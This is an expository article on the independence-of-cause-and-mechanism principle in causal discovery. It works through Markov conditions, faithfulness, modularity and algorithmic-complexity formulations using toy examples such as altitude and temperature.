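# The Independence of Cause and Mechanism in Causal Discovery

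## Two variables and two ways to factor their distribution

Causal discovery is the attempt to work out from data, usually non-experimental, which variables cause which. Controlled experiments are still the best way to settle the question, but many would be too expensive, unethical or physically impossible. In the smallest version of the problem, someone has measured two variables, X and Y, many times, has found that they are statistically dependent, and wants to know whether X causes Y or Y causes X. One proposed basis for an answer is the independence of cause and mechanism (the independence principle), according to which the distribution of a cause carries no information about the process that turns the cause into its effect.

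Altitude and temperature are the usual example. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij et al., 2014) pairs the altitudes of 349 German weather stations, which range from sea level to 2,960 metres, with their mean temperatures from 1961 to 1990. Temperature drops by roughly one degree Celsius for every 100 metres of height. Altitude clearly affects temperature and not the reverse, since a thermometer carried up by a balloon shows a lower reading, whereas heating a town does not change its altitude. But this conclusion depends on knowing what the numbers measure. Someone given the two columns without labels would have only the statistical pattern to go on.

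### The same table, factored twice

A toy version makes the difficulty exact. Take 100 invented cities, each either low or high and either warm or cold.

| | Warm | Cold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| High | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 56 | 44 | 100 |

A probability distribution assigns a probability to each possible outcome. The joint distribution, P(altitude, temperature), gives the probability of each combination of values, shown in the four inner cells (0.48, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.32). A marginal distribution covers one variable and ignores the other. The totals give the marginal probabilities, such as P(low) = 0.6 and P(warm) = 0.56. A conditional distribution covers one variable within a group that shares a value of the other. Of the 60 low cities, 48 are warm, so P(warm | low) is 0.8, while P(warm | high) is 0.2. Two variables are independent when the conditional distribution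 of one is the same for every value of the other. Here 0.8 differs from 0.2, so altitude and temperature are dependent.

The joint distribution can be factored in two ways, each multiplying a marginal by the matching conditional. Starting with altitude gives P(low) × P(warm | low) = 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and starting with temperature gives P(warm) × P(low | warm) = 56/100 × 48/56 = 0.48. The two products are equal for every cell of any such table, by the definition of conditional probability. The factorisation P(altitude)P(temperature | altitude) follows the causal direction, and P(temperature)P(altitude | temperature) follows the reverse. Both fit the data equally well, however many cities are included. The number of parameters does not distinguish them either, since the first needs three (0.6, 0.8 and 0.2) and so does the second (0.56, about 0.86 and about 0.27).

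### Interventions and causal graphs

The two causal directions differ in what happens under an intervention. An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it, and leaves every other process in the system unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, whose flame normally depends on the gas level and the igniter. A cook who pours in kerosene and lights it with a match has intervened on the flame. This changes how the meat cooks but not the position of the gas knob. In a randomised drug trial, a coin flip likewise decides who takes the drug, so education and health insurance no longer affect this.

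The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(x) for setting X to the value x. Using this notation, Mooij and colleagues define X as a cause of Y if the distribution of Y after do(x) differs from its distribution after do(x′) for at least one pair of values. Conditioning and intervening can give very different results. Of the warm cities in the table, 86 per cent are low, so P(low | warm) is 0.86. If someone heated all 100 cities until they were warm, 60 per cent would still be low, because heating doesn't change a city's altitude, so P(low | do(warm)) is 0.6. In the causal direction, conditioning and intervening give the same result, provided that nothing else influences both variables. Moving a high city down to the plain gives it the same 0.8 chance of being warm that low cities already have. This is why P(temperature | altitude) can represent a mechanism, the process that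 produces the effect from the cause. P(altitude | temperature) is equally valid mathematically, but no process produces a city's altitude from its temperature.

A causal graph shows such relationships as a diagram, with arrows from direct causes to their effects. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the diagram includes. Altitude is a direct cause of temperature in a diagram of just those two variables, but an indirect one if air pressure is placed between them. Causal discovery mostly uses graphs without loops, which leave out feedback. For example, higher temperatures melt sea ice that would have reflected sunlight, which raises temperatures further.

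A confounder is a common cause of two variables and is often unobserved. Countries with more breeding pairs of storks also have more human births, and a plausible confounder is land area, since large countries tend to have more of both. Latitude is a possible confounder in the German weather data. The mountains are all in the south, so latitude affects both a station's altitude and its temperature. Mooij and colleagues reason that this confounding alone should make high stations warmer. High stations are colder, so they conclude that the direct effect of altitude outweighs the confounding.

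### Reichenbach's common cause principle

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a link between statistical dependence and causation in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. If two events A and B occur together more often than they would if they were independent, then A causes B, B causes A, or a third factor causes both. In the third case, the common cause must account for all of the dependence, so A and B are independent among occasions when it is present and among occasions when it is absent. Reichenbach described this by saying that the common cause "screens off" one event from the other.

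Reichenbach's own illustration was a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. In a numerical version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020), the food is bad on one night in ten, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise. Each is therefore ill on 17 per cent of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on about 2.9 per cent of nights, but they are both ill on 7.3 per cent. The excess disappears among the nights with bad food, when both are ill 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the time, as independence predicts.

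Philosophers still dispute how far the principle reaches. Elliott Sober pointed out that Venetian sea levels and London bread prices have both risen for centuries without any plausible causal link. Defenders reply that successive years are not independent draws from one stable distribution, so the pattern in the sample is not a dependence in Reichenbach's sense. But the same reasoning applies to many textbook cases, including the theatre troupe, because an actor who is ill today is more likely to be ill tomorrow. Quantum physics supplies harder cases. Measurements on widely separated entangled particles are correlated, and theorems rule out any common cause that satisfies certain plausible locality conditions. A dependence can also come from how the data were collected, for example if the sample includes only certain cases.

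For the altitude data these worries are unlikely to apply, and the principle leaves three possibilities: altitude causes temperature, temperature causes altitude, or something else causes both. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, note that the three causal graphs can generate the same class of joint distributions over X and Y, so passive observation alone cannot distinguish them.

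### What a third variable adds

With more than two variables, the joint distribution sometimes reveals the causal direction. Under the causal Markov condition, a modern descendant of Reichenbach's principle, each variable in a causal graph is independent, given its direct causes, of every variable that is not among its direct or indirect effects. If altitude affected snow cover only through temperature, then among places with the same temperature, knowing the altitude would not help predict the snow. Equivalently, the joint distribution is the product of each variable's distribution given its direct causes. For altitude, temperature and snow, the product is P(altitude)P(temperature | altitude)P(snow | temperature).

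Faithfulness is the converse assumption, that every conditional independence in the data comes from the causal graph, not from parameters that happen to cancel. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, construct a violation in which the effects along two routes between the same variables cancel. Suppose, for illustration, that each unit of X adds 2 to Y, each unit of Y adds 3 to Z, and each unit of X also directly subtracts 6 from Z. The indirect effect of +6 and the direct effect of −6 cancel, so X and Z are independent even though X influences Z by both routes.

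Under both assumptions, patterns of independence are evidence about which arrows the graph contains. If X and Y are each linked to Z but not to each other, four graphs are possible.

| Causal graph | X and Y overall | X and Y given Z |
|---|---|---|
| X → Z → Y | dependent | independent |
| X ← Z ← Y | dependent | independent |
| X ← Z → Y | dependent | independent |
| X → Z ← Y | independent | dependent |

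The first three graphs have the same pattern of independences, so no test of independence can distinguish them. The last graph is a collider, meaning that two arrows point into Z, and its pattern differs from that of the other three.

Two unrelated causes can become dependent once their common effect is known. For example, let X be an empty battery, Y a broken starter motor and Z a car that will not start. Suppose each fault affects one car in ten, independently of the other, and a car fails to start if and only if it has at least one of them. Across all cars, knowing the state of the battery does not help predict the state of the starter. Among the 19 per cent of cars that will not start, about 53 per cent have a broken starter. But if the battery of such a car is charged, the starter must be broken, and if the battery is empty, the probability of a broken starter falls back to 10 per cent.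 A mechanic who sees only cars that will not start would therefore find the two faults strongly related, though neither influences the other.

Algorithms such as PC, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, use this pattern. PC begins with a link between every pair of variables and deletes a link whenever the pair tests as independent, with or without holding other variables fixed. It then looks for colliders and draws their arrows, which can determine the direction of other links. Suppose a fourth variable W, the driver arriving late for work, is linked only to Z. If the arrow ran from W to Z, then X → Z ← W would be another collider, and empty batteries would be independent of lateness. Since they are not, the arrow must run from Z to W.

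Besides the Markov condition and faithfulness, the method in its basic form requires that the data contain every common cause of the measured variables and that the tests return the right answers. Averin and colleagues consider the last requirement the most fragile in practice. If a test wrongly indicates independence, the method deletes a real link, which can then lead to errors in the direction of other arrows.

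### Why two variables are not enough

Even perfect independence tests can only narrow the candidates to one Markov equivalence class, a set of causal graphs that all imply the same conditional independences. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved in 1990 that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders (counting only colliders whose two causes are not linked to each other). *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) restates the theorem.

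The graphs X → Y and Y → X are Markov equivalent because they have the same single link and two variables cannot form a collider. With no third variable to condition on, the only available test is whether X and Y are dependent, and both graphs are compatible with dependence. The problem persists in large datasets and large graphs. Marx and Vreeken (2021) point out in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* that going beyond the equivalence class in a large network comes down to deciding the direction between two variables.

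Modelling the randomness explicitly does not by itself identify the causal direction. A simulation in the causal direction could draw each city's altitude and then, independently, a random number N between 0 and 1, making a low city warm if N is below 0.8 and a high city warm if N is below 0.2. A second simulation could draw the temperature first and then an independent random number M between 0 and 1, making a warm city low if M is below about 0.86 and a cold city low if M is below about 0.27. Both simulations reproduce the table, and in both the noise is independent of the starting variable. Any joint distribution of two variables allows both constructions.

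Telling the two factorisations apart requires information from outside the single table, such as data from another environment, meaning a setting, period or population in which some of the distributions may differ. In an example from *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024), the environments are countries, and the distribution of altitudes varies between them while the effect of altitude on temperature stays the same. Suppose a second, more mountainous country has only 20 low cities in 100, and altitude affects temperature there as it does in the first. P(warm | low) is still 0.8, but P(low | warm) falls from 0.86 to 0.5 because half of the warm cities are now high ones. Both factorisations still fit perfectly within each country, and the difference between them appears only when the countries are compared.

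The other source is an assumption strong enough to work on one dataset. The usual first step, which Mooij and colleagues take, is to assume that there are no confounders, feedback or selective sampling, which leaves only X → Y and Y → X. Choosing between those two takes a further assumption about causal processes. Some methods restrict the form of the mechanism, for instance by requiring the effect to be a function of the cause plus independent noise. The independence principle instead restricts how the two factors may relate to each other. P(altitude) should contain no information about P(temperature | altitude), whereas P(temperature) may well contain information about P(altitude | temperature).

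## What the principle claims about cause and mechanism

Writers on causal discovery use the name of the independence principle for at least three different claims. The broadest formulation, which Bernhard Schölkopf developed with Dominik Janzing, Jonas Peters and others, covers any number of variables. Schölkopf (2019) states in *Causality for Machine Learning* that the process behind a system's variables consists of "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other". With two variables, the modules are the distribution of the cause and the mechanism. Schölkopf distinguishes influencing from informing and splits the principle into a claim about each. He also regards the independence of noise as a special case of the principle.

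In the example of altitude and temperature, the claim about influence is that the distribution of cities' altitudes and the effect of altitude on temperature can each change without changing the other. People could build more towns in the mountains without altering how air cools with height, and a change in the climate could alter the temperature at every altitude without moving any towns. The claim about information is that someone who learns that 60 per cent of the cities are low learns nothing about how likely a low city or a high city is to be warm. The claim about noise is that whatever else affects a city's temperature, such as its distance from the sea, is statistically independent of its altitude. Strictly speaking, the independence principle is the claim about information. The other two often appear as reasons for believing it or as consequences of it.

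### Why none of the three implies another

Suppose that one machine paints balls red or blue, and an operator sets the probability of red on a dial. A second machine stamps each red ball with a probability set on a second dial, and never stamps blue balls. The operator sets the first dial to 0.7341 and copies that number to the second. Each dial can still be turned without moving the other, so cause and mechanism are separately changeable. But the settings share information, because anyone who reads the first dial and suspects that the operator copied it can guess the second, and a full description of the two machines needs to include the number only once.

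Schölkopf's illustration, the Beuchet chair, has the same structure. This optical illusion consists of two separate parts that look like a single chair from one vantage point. It works because the brain assumes that an object and the position it is viewed from are unrelated, which is nearly always true. Walking around the room does not move the parts, but the vantage point is matched to their arrangement, so a person who knows the arrangement could calculate where to stand.

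Suppose instead that the operator set the dials to 0.7341 and 0.2986 without coordinating them, and that a technician then welded them together. Turning one now turns the other, so they can no longer be changed separately. But the settings are as unrelated as they were before the welding, and a visitor who reads one still cannot guess the other. The philosopher James Woodward draws the same distinction in *Flagpoles anyone?* (2022). He notes that the claim that P(Y | X) can change independently of P(X) is "different in content" from the claim that they are informationally independent, although he thinks the two often go together.

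Independent noise does not rule out shared information either, because such noise can always be found in both directions, as the two simulations of the cities showed. *Non-statistical notions of independence in causal discovery* (Janzing, 2019) gives a case in which only one of the two claims holds. Y has a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), and X is 1 if Y lies above some threshold and 0 otherwise. For example, Y could be the level of a river and X an alarm that sounds when the water is high. If the threshold is one standard deviation above the mean, the alarm sounds about 15.9 per cent of the time.

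If the alarm caused the river's level, the mechanism would have to draw levels from the lower part of the bell curve while the alarm is silent and from the upper tail while it sounds. A mechanism with noise independent of the alarm can do this, but the two pieces join into a bell curve only if the alarm sounds 15.9 per cent of the time. If it sounded half the time, the probability density of the level would jump more than fivefold at the threshold. Someone who knows only P(level | alarm) can therefore describe P(alarm) very briefly, as the one distribution that makes the level Gaussian. Janzing rejects this causal direction because it requires P(alarm) to be tuned to P(level | alarm).

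In the opposite case, the noise depends on the cause, but nobody has matched the mechanism to the distribution of the cause. Suppose that each unit of a drug lowers blood pressure by 2 points, and that doctors prescribe one more unit for every 3 points of additional initial pressure. Patients who take one more unit will then end up with a pressure 1 point higher on average. The initial pressure acts as noise that is strongly related to the dose. An experimenter could still randomise the doses without changing what the drug does, and knowing the drug's effect per unit doesn't help predict how many patients take each dose. However, the initial pressure is a confounder, so P(final pressure | dose) no longer represents the mechanism.

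Schölkopf counts independent noise as part of the principle because noise can select between mechanisms. In the earlier simulation of 100 cities, a random number N between 0 and 1 selected one of three rules for each city. A city with N below 0.2 is warm at any altitude, a city with N between 0.2 and 0.8 is warm only if it is low, and a city with N above 0.8 is always cold. If N depended on altitude, the cause, then a city's altitude would carry information about which mechanism applies there. The principle covers more than independent noise. Schölkopf gives the example of an effect that is an exact function of its cause. The mechanism then has no noise, but we can still ask whether the shape of the function is related to the distribution of the cause.

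Woodward treats independent noise as one case of a broader assumption, that causes with no causal connection to each other are statistically independent. The height of a flagpole and the angle of the sun together determine the length of its shadow. Across many poles and times of day, height and angle are independent. If the shadow and the angle caused the height instead, the two causes would be correlated, since shadows lengthen as the sun sinks, and the correlation would have no explanation. In two-variable methods that rely on noise, the unobserved noise plays the role of the sun's angle.

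Philosophers disagree about whether such independences are the basis of causal direction or only a good sign of it. *Flagpoles anyone?* presents them as part of the "worldly infrastructure" behind causal direction. A reply, *Running up the flagpole to see if anyone salutes*, objects that any link between statistical independence and causal direction is contingent. Woodward had already granted that the link is an empirical matter and would not hold in every conceivable world, so the remaining dispute is whether something contingent can be the basis of causal direction. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, explains the success of causal inference by systems of laws whose exogenous noise terms (those the system does not determine) are independent of one another.

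### Statistical independence and modularity

The principle is that the distribution of the cause and the mechanism are independent, not that X and Y are statistically independent. In the table of cities, altitude and temperature are dependent, but the principle concerns the relation between the number 0.6, the share of low cities, and the pair 0.8 and 0.2. An effect normally carries much information about its cause, and as Schölkopf points out, many of the variables in a causal graph will be dependent even if all the mechanisms are independent of one another. The variables can also be independent when the cause's distribution and the mechanism are not. If the operator's second machine stamped every ball with the copied probability of 0.7341, whatever its colour, colour and stamp would be statistically independent, but the two dial settings would share all their information.

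Modularity is easier to confuse with the principle, since it requires that the parts of a whole system of causes can be changed separately. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright, its best-known critic, gives two versions. In the first, the law that governs one effect can be replaced while every other law stays the same. In the second, which is the one she attacks, "each effect in the system has one cause all its own", and an experimenter could use this cause to set the effect to any value without disturbing the rest. Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, names Pearl, Woodward, the philosopher Daniel Hausman and several economists among those who treat some form of modularity as universal.

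Cartwright's counterexample is a toaster. When the bread is done, a lever moves forward, pushing the rack open and breaking the electrical circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever and must move exactly as it does, so no separate cause can move only the rack. Cartwright rejects counting the bolts as such a cause because she thinks this confuses the causes at work inside a toaster with the facts that make it a toaster. She adds that universal modularity would seem to make it impossible to build a bomb that nobody can defuse. If the bomb were sealed so that no step could be altered alone, the principle would imply that the steps inside were not causing each other.

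If Cartwright is right, modularity is not a general truth about causation. The independence principle could still hold, because it applies to a single distribution that nobody has changed or tried to change. The two copied dials are modular but violate the principle, and the two welded dials satisfy it without being modular. The toaster example does undermine one argument for the principle, which is that cause and mechanism share no information because they can always be varied separately.

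### From autonomy to information

Separate changeability is the oldest of the three claims. Schölkopf traces it to the Norwegian economists Ragnar Frisch and Trygve Haavelmo in the 1940s. Frisch held that the most basic question about a relation was "How autonomous is it?" For example, an equation for household spending is autonomous if it would still hold after a reform of business taxes. In 1944, Haavelmo explicitly assumed that changing one of a model's structural equations leaves the others unchanged.

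Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, turned the idea into a test of causal order. According to the economist Kevin Hoover, Simon's test identifies the true order as the one that is invariant under the right sort of intervention. Cartwright reads Simon's account as requiring that each factor can vary separately. All these writers asked what would happen to one equation if somebody altered another, not whether the two had anything in common as they stood.

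Hausman and Woodward connected the idea to probability through the causal Markov condition. In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (1999), they argue that anyone who accepts that causes can be used to manipulate their effects is implicitly committed to this condition. After Cartwright's criticism, they conceded in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004) that the original argument had gaps, and rebuilt it. *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006) holds that the argument is invalid, and that even its intended conclusion is substantially weaker than the Markov condition. It attributes this to the definition of modularity, which refers to independence between pairs of variables and to interventions that cut a variable off from its usual causes.

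Pearl likewise says that a causal mechanism stays the same when outside influences act on other mechanisms. He also uses a related idea, stability, which is his name for faithfulness. An independence is stable if it survives changes in the parameters. In the earlier example of two routes that cancel, the slightest change to the effect along either route would make X and Z dependent again. In a passage that Schölkopf quotes, Pearl therefore suggests that causal discovery may work best on data collected over time under slightly changing conditions, because the changes destroy accidental independences and leave only those that come from the causal structure.

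The computer scientists Jan Lemeire and Erik Dirkx proposed in 2006 that, if a causal graph is correct, the shortest description of the joint distribution consists of separate descriptions of each variable's distribution given its direct causes. *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) explains that this postulate was mainly used to justify faithfulness. Routes cancel only if their parameters are adjusted to one another, and this adjustment makes a shorter description possible. In the same example, once the effects 2 and 3 are written down, the direct effect of −6 need not be listed, because it is minus their product. The postulate still applies when no conditional independence reveals the adjustment, which is why it could help with two variables.

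Janzing and Schölkopf reached a similar position from a preference for simplicity. They had earlier proposed choosing the causal graph whose factors are simplest, an idea they call vague in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (2008). Their new theory was meant to explain why the factors in the causal direction should tend to be simpler. It also borrowed an idea from defences of faithfulness, that "nature chooses" the factors independently of each other. If the parameters are drawn from a continuous range, exact cancellations have probability zero. Janzing and Schölkopf asked whether two relations look as though they came from separate sources, even if neither ever changes, whereas Frisch and Haavelmo had asked whether a relation would survive a reform.

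Later texts combine the idea that mechanisms can be changed separately with the idea that they share no information. Lemeire and Steenhaut, in *Inference of Graphical Causal Models*, want each conditional distribution to correspond to "independent parts of reality that can be changed independently". If some of the conditionals share information and can be compressed together, Lemeire and Steenhaut consider modularity implausible and suspect a "meta-mechanism" that governs several mechanisms at once. In *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics* (2015), cause and mechanism are "independently chosen by nature" and for that reason have no algorithmic information in common. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) adds the mechanisms to the causal graph as extra nodes with no arrows pointing at them. Their independence then follows from a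 Markov condition, as it would for two unrelated causes.

### How two fixed objects can be independent

It is unclear what "independence" means in this principle. Statistical independence is a relation between quantities that vary. Battery failures are independent of starter failures because, over many cars, one is no more common when the other is present. But the table of cities has only one P(altitude), which is 0.6 and 0.4, and only one P(temperature | altitude). Neither varies from city to city, so it makes no sense to ask whether 0.6 is statistically independent of 0.8. Woodward says that independence here "obviously cannot mean statistical or probabilistic independence", since a causal generalisation is not a random variable. He does not think it is causal independence in any straightforward sense either.

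Woodward's own reading is counterfactual, meaning that the mechanism would still hold if the distribution of the cause were different. On this view, informational independence is a fallible substitute for an experiment that nobody has carried out. It lets researchers infer something about what would happen under an intervention from a single dataset, but only once they have specified what it means for one distribution to be informative about another.

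A statement of the principle must specify whose information it concerns. Janzing (2021), in *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason*, distinguishes an ontic reading, about the mechanisms themselves, from an epistemic one, about somebody's beliefs. Suppose a statistician knows that 56 per cent of the cities are warm and that a high city is warm with probability 0.2, but does not know how many are low or how often low cities are warm. If she then learns that 60 per cent are low, she can calculate that P(warm | low) is 0.8. If she learns that 90 per cent are low, the answer is 0.6. The distribution of altitudes is highly informative to her about the mechanism because of what she already knew about the effect, even though the distribution and the mechanism are unrelated in the world. Janzing concludes that an epistemic version of the principle can hold only for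 beliefs formed before anyone has observed cause and effect together.

The ontic reading needs a definition of independence that applies to the objects themselves, and the literature offers two. The algorithmic definition treats P(cause) and P(effect | cause) as strings, which are independent if the shortest program that outputs both is no shorter, up to a small constant, than the shortest separate programs combined. Under the probabilistic definition, the two distributions are random draws, and they are independent if the draws are statistically independent across the many possible pairs.

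## The algorithmic formulation: no shorter joint description

The algorithmic definition measures information by compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string s, written K(s), is the length of the shortest program that outputs s and then stops. For example, 1,000 digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity, because a short program can print "01" 500 times. The results of 1,000 tosses of a fair coin almost always have a complexity of about 1,000 bits, because they follow no rule and the program has to list them.

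Shannon entropy, the usual measure of information, applies to random variables, whereas Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single object. Kolmogorov complexity therefore suits mechanisms, since a given system has only one. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen add that statistical information is an awkward measure for mechanisms because a deterministic function generally neither creates nor destroys information.

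The complexity of a string depends on the programming language, but its complexities in any two languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits. This is because adding an interpreter lets a program written in one language run in another, and the interpreter has the same length for every string. Equations between complexities therefore hold only up to a constant, which is negligible for long strings but can matter a great deal for short ones.

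### Information that two strings share

The conditional complexity K(t | s) is the length of the shortest program that outputs t given s as input. The algorithmic mutual information I(s : t) is the number of bits saved by compressing s and t together instead of separately, K(s) + K(t) − K(s, t). Suppose s records 1,000 coin tosses, and t consists of the first 600 followed by 400 new ones. Each string has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, but a program can output both with about 1,400 bits, so I(s : t) is about 600 bits.

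The amount by which s shortens the description of t is the same number, K(t) − K(t | s\*) = 1,000 − 400 = 600, where s\* is the shortest program for s. This program contains slightly more information than s, because running s\* produces s, but no general method can find s\* from s. Marx and Vreeken note that conditioning on s itself would introduce an error that grows with the logarithm of the string's length. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* credits Andrei Kolmogorov and Leonid Levin with first proving a version of the rule that K(s, t) = K(s) + K(t | s\*).

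If a distribution P generates pairs of strings, the average of I(s : t) is close to Shannon's mutual information, as *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) explains. But the average can be up to K(P) bits below Shannon's value or 2K(P) bits above it, which matters if P is complicated. Suppose two people each toss the same 1,000 numbered coins many times, and each coin has a strong bias towards either heads or tails. Given the biases, their results are statistically independent. But each record reveals every coin's bias, so a program that outputs both records needs to list the biases only once, and the records share about 1,000 bits. Janzing and Schölkopf use a similar construction to show that algorithmic dependence can come from a relation between distributions, even when the samples are statistically independent.

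### The algorithmic Markov condition

Janzing and Schölkopf extend the causal Markov condition from random variables to single objects, such as texts or machines. Each node of the causal graph is a string that describes an object. Under the algorithmic Markov condition, an object shares no algorithmic information with its non-effects, given the shortest description of its direct causes.

For example, suppose a text A contains 10,000 bits of information. One scribe copies A to make B, introducing random errors that take 100 bits to list. Another scribe copies B to make C, introducing another 100 bits of errors. The causal graph is A → B → C. Given B, A doesn't help compress C, because the scribe who wrote C never saw A.

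The condition has three equivalent forms. The local form is the statement above about one object and its non-effects. In the recursive form, the shortest description of all the strings consists of the shortest description of each string given its direct causes. For the manuscripts, this gives K(A, B, C) = K(A) + K(B | A\*) + K(C | B\*) = 10,200 bits, compared with roughly 30,000 bits for three separate descriptions. In the global form, any two groups of strings share no information given a third group that blocks every path between them. A string in the middle of a chain or a fork blocks the path if it belongs to the third group. A collider blocks the path unless the third group includes the collider or one of its effects.

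Suppose an editor makes a book by mixing the lines of two unrelated texts in an arbitrary order. Anyone who has the book and one of the texts can then recover the other by taking the remaining lines.

The main step in the proof of equivalence turns complexities into probabilities. Janzing and Schölkopf assign a string with complexity K a probability proportional to 2^(−K), so that adding complexities corresponds to multiplying probabilities. The known equivalence for statistical independence then carries over.

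The condition also has the same limitation as its statistical counterpart. K(A) + K(B | A\*) and K(B) + K(A | B\*) both equal K(A, B), so the graph C → B → A gives the manuscripts the same total of 10,200 bits. As Marx and Vreeken point out, the algorithmic Markov condition can therefore identify a causal graph only up to its Markov equivalence class. With two strings, it cannot distinguish cause from effect.

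Janzing and Schölkopf derive the Markov condition from a model in which causal processes are programs. For each string x, a short program q computes x from its direct causes and an additional input n, so that x = q(direct causes, n). In the manuscripts, q is the instruction to copy with errors and n is the list of errors. The additional inputs share no algorithmic information with one another. Once these inputs are added to the graph as nodes, each string's parents determine it completely, and the condition follows.

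The Church–Turing thesis motivates the model. In one formulation, it holds that a Turing machine, an idealised computer, can simulate every real-world process. The model therefore excludes some mathematically well-defined relations. For example, one could define a string y as the complexity K(x) of another string x, but no program computes K(x) for every x, and Janzing and Schölkopf doubt that any physical process could.

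The programs can also be long, provided they are independent of one another. If two scribes encrypt unrelated texts with the same complicated cipher, the results will share information that the texts do not, so the graph is missing a link between the ciphers. Janzing and Schölkopf treat the independence of mechanisms as a first principle. They do not derive it from the rule that shared information always requires a causal explanation. That would be circular, because they derived the rule from the model, which already assumes independent mechanisms.

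### The postulate and the inequality

To apply this to two random variables, Janzing and Schölkopf picture a source that emits values of X according to P(X) and a machine that turns each value into a value of Y according to P(Y | X). The earlier machines, one painting balls and the other stamping them, are an example. The two distributions are lasting properties of the source and the machine, whichever value passes between them. If the distributions share a lot of information, as when an operator copies one dial's setting to the other, something besides the balls passing between the machines must connect their designs.

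This requires a complexity for distributions. *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* (2017) defines K(P) as the length of the shortest program that, given a value x and a precision, outputs P(x) to that precision. Janzing and Schölkopf use Lemeire and Dirkx's postulate as a test: a causal graph is acceptable only if the shortest descriptions of its factors, put end to end, are the shortest description of the joint distribution. For X → Y, this means

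K(P(X, Y)) = K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)),

or equivalently I(P(X) : P(Y | X)) = 0, in both cases up to a constant. If no graph passes, Janzing and Schölkopf suspect a confounder, selective sampling or feedback.

Papers disagree on whether the postulate follows from the Markov condition. *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* treats the postulate as a special case of the rule that shared information indicates a causal link, applied to the source and the machine. Wendong, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025), in *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression*, argue that neither the postulate nor the Markov condition can be derived from the other. The Markov condition applies to strings, and a distribution can be written as a string in many ways. On their view, the postulate rests directly on the independence principle, and the theorems about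 strings do not support it.

Once we accept the postulate, two lines are enough to prove that the causal direction never has the longer description, up to a constant:

1. K(P(cause)) + K(P(effect | cause)) = K(P(cause, effect)), by the postulate.
2. K(P(cause, effect)) ≤ K(P(effect)) + K(P(cause | effect)), because a program that contains both factors of the reverse direction can multiply them to obtain the joint distribution.

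Therefore K(P(cause)) + K(P(effect | cause)) ≤ K(P(effect)) + K(P(cause | effect)). The second line is true of any factorisation, so all the causal content is in the first. The reverse direction is longer by exactly the information that its two factors share, I(P(effect) : P(cause | effect)). New methods still start from this inequality but replace Kolmogorov complexity with computable codes, as in *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (2026).

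### Two bell curves and a sigmoid

Janzing and Schölkopf illustrate the postulate with a binary cause that shifts the mean of a Gaussian effect. Suppose a machine fills bags of flour on a low or high setting, and a fair coin selects the setting for each bag. X is −1 for the low setting and 1 for the high one. At each setting, the bag's weight Y has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ + λX and standard deviation σ. If μ is 500 grams, λ is 10 grams and σ is 5 grams, the weights form two bell curves, centred on 490 and 510 grams.

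The alternative is that the weight causes X. A source would then produce bags whose weights form two equal bell curves, and a sorter would weigh each bag and label it −1 or 1. The sorter's rule has to be P(X | Y), which Bayes' theorem determines. The odds that a bag of weight y has X = 1 are the density of the upper curve at y divided by that of the lower curve, which equals e^(2λ(y − μ)/σ²). The probability that X = 1 is therefore an S-shaped (sigmoid) function of the weight, equal to 0.5 at 500 grams and about 0.83 at 502 grams.

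The sigmoid has only two parameters, its centre μ and its steepness λ/σ², and the parameters of the two bell curves determine both. Suppose each number takes 10 bits to describe and μ, λ and σ are unrelated.

| Factorisation | Marginal | Conditional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal direction | P(X): a fair coin, about 0 bits | P(Y given X): μ, λ and σ, 30 bits | 30 bits |
| Reverse direction | P(Y): μ, λ and σ, 30 bits | P(X given Y): μ and λ/σ², 20 bits | 50 bits |

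The joint distribution needs only μ, λ and σ, or 30 bits. Describing it in the causal direction also takes 30 bits, while the reverse direction takes 20 more because P(Y) and P(X | Y) share 20 bits of information. If the weight caused the label, whoever built the sorter would have had to match its centre and steepness to the distribution of the bags, which the postulate rules out.

Now suppose the sorter's settings are unrelated to the bags, for example a centre of 507 grams and a much gentler slope. The weights of the bags labelled −1 then have two humps instead of a single bell curve, because the sorter also puts this label on many bags from the upper curve. The joint distribution is now more complicated, and describing it takes three numbers for the bags and two for the sorter, or 50 bits. (Janzing and Schölkopf count six parameters, but a sigmoid of this form depends only on its centre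 and steepness.) P(Y) and P(X | Y) also need 50 bits when described separately, so they share no information and the weight is an acceptable cause of the label.

The original causal direction now fails the condition, because the joint distribution has a shorter description. Describing P(Y | X) takes all five numbers, and describing P(X) separately adds the proportion of bags with the label 1, for a total of 60 bits. But P(Y | X) determines this proportion, since only one proportion combines the two groups of bags into two equal bell curves. The river alarm had the same problem.

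### What a comparison can decide

In the flour example, the 20 shared bits are enough to reject the sorter without considering the filling machine. This makes the postulate stronger than a preference for simplicity, which can only rank explanations. The postulate can also reject every candidate graph, whereas a method that always chooses the shorter total will pick a causal direction even when the true explanation is a confounder. A shorter total is therefore evidence for a causal direction only if one of the two directions is correct.

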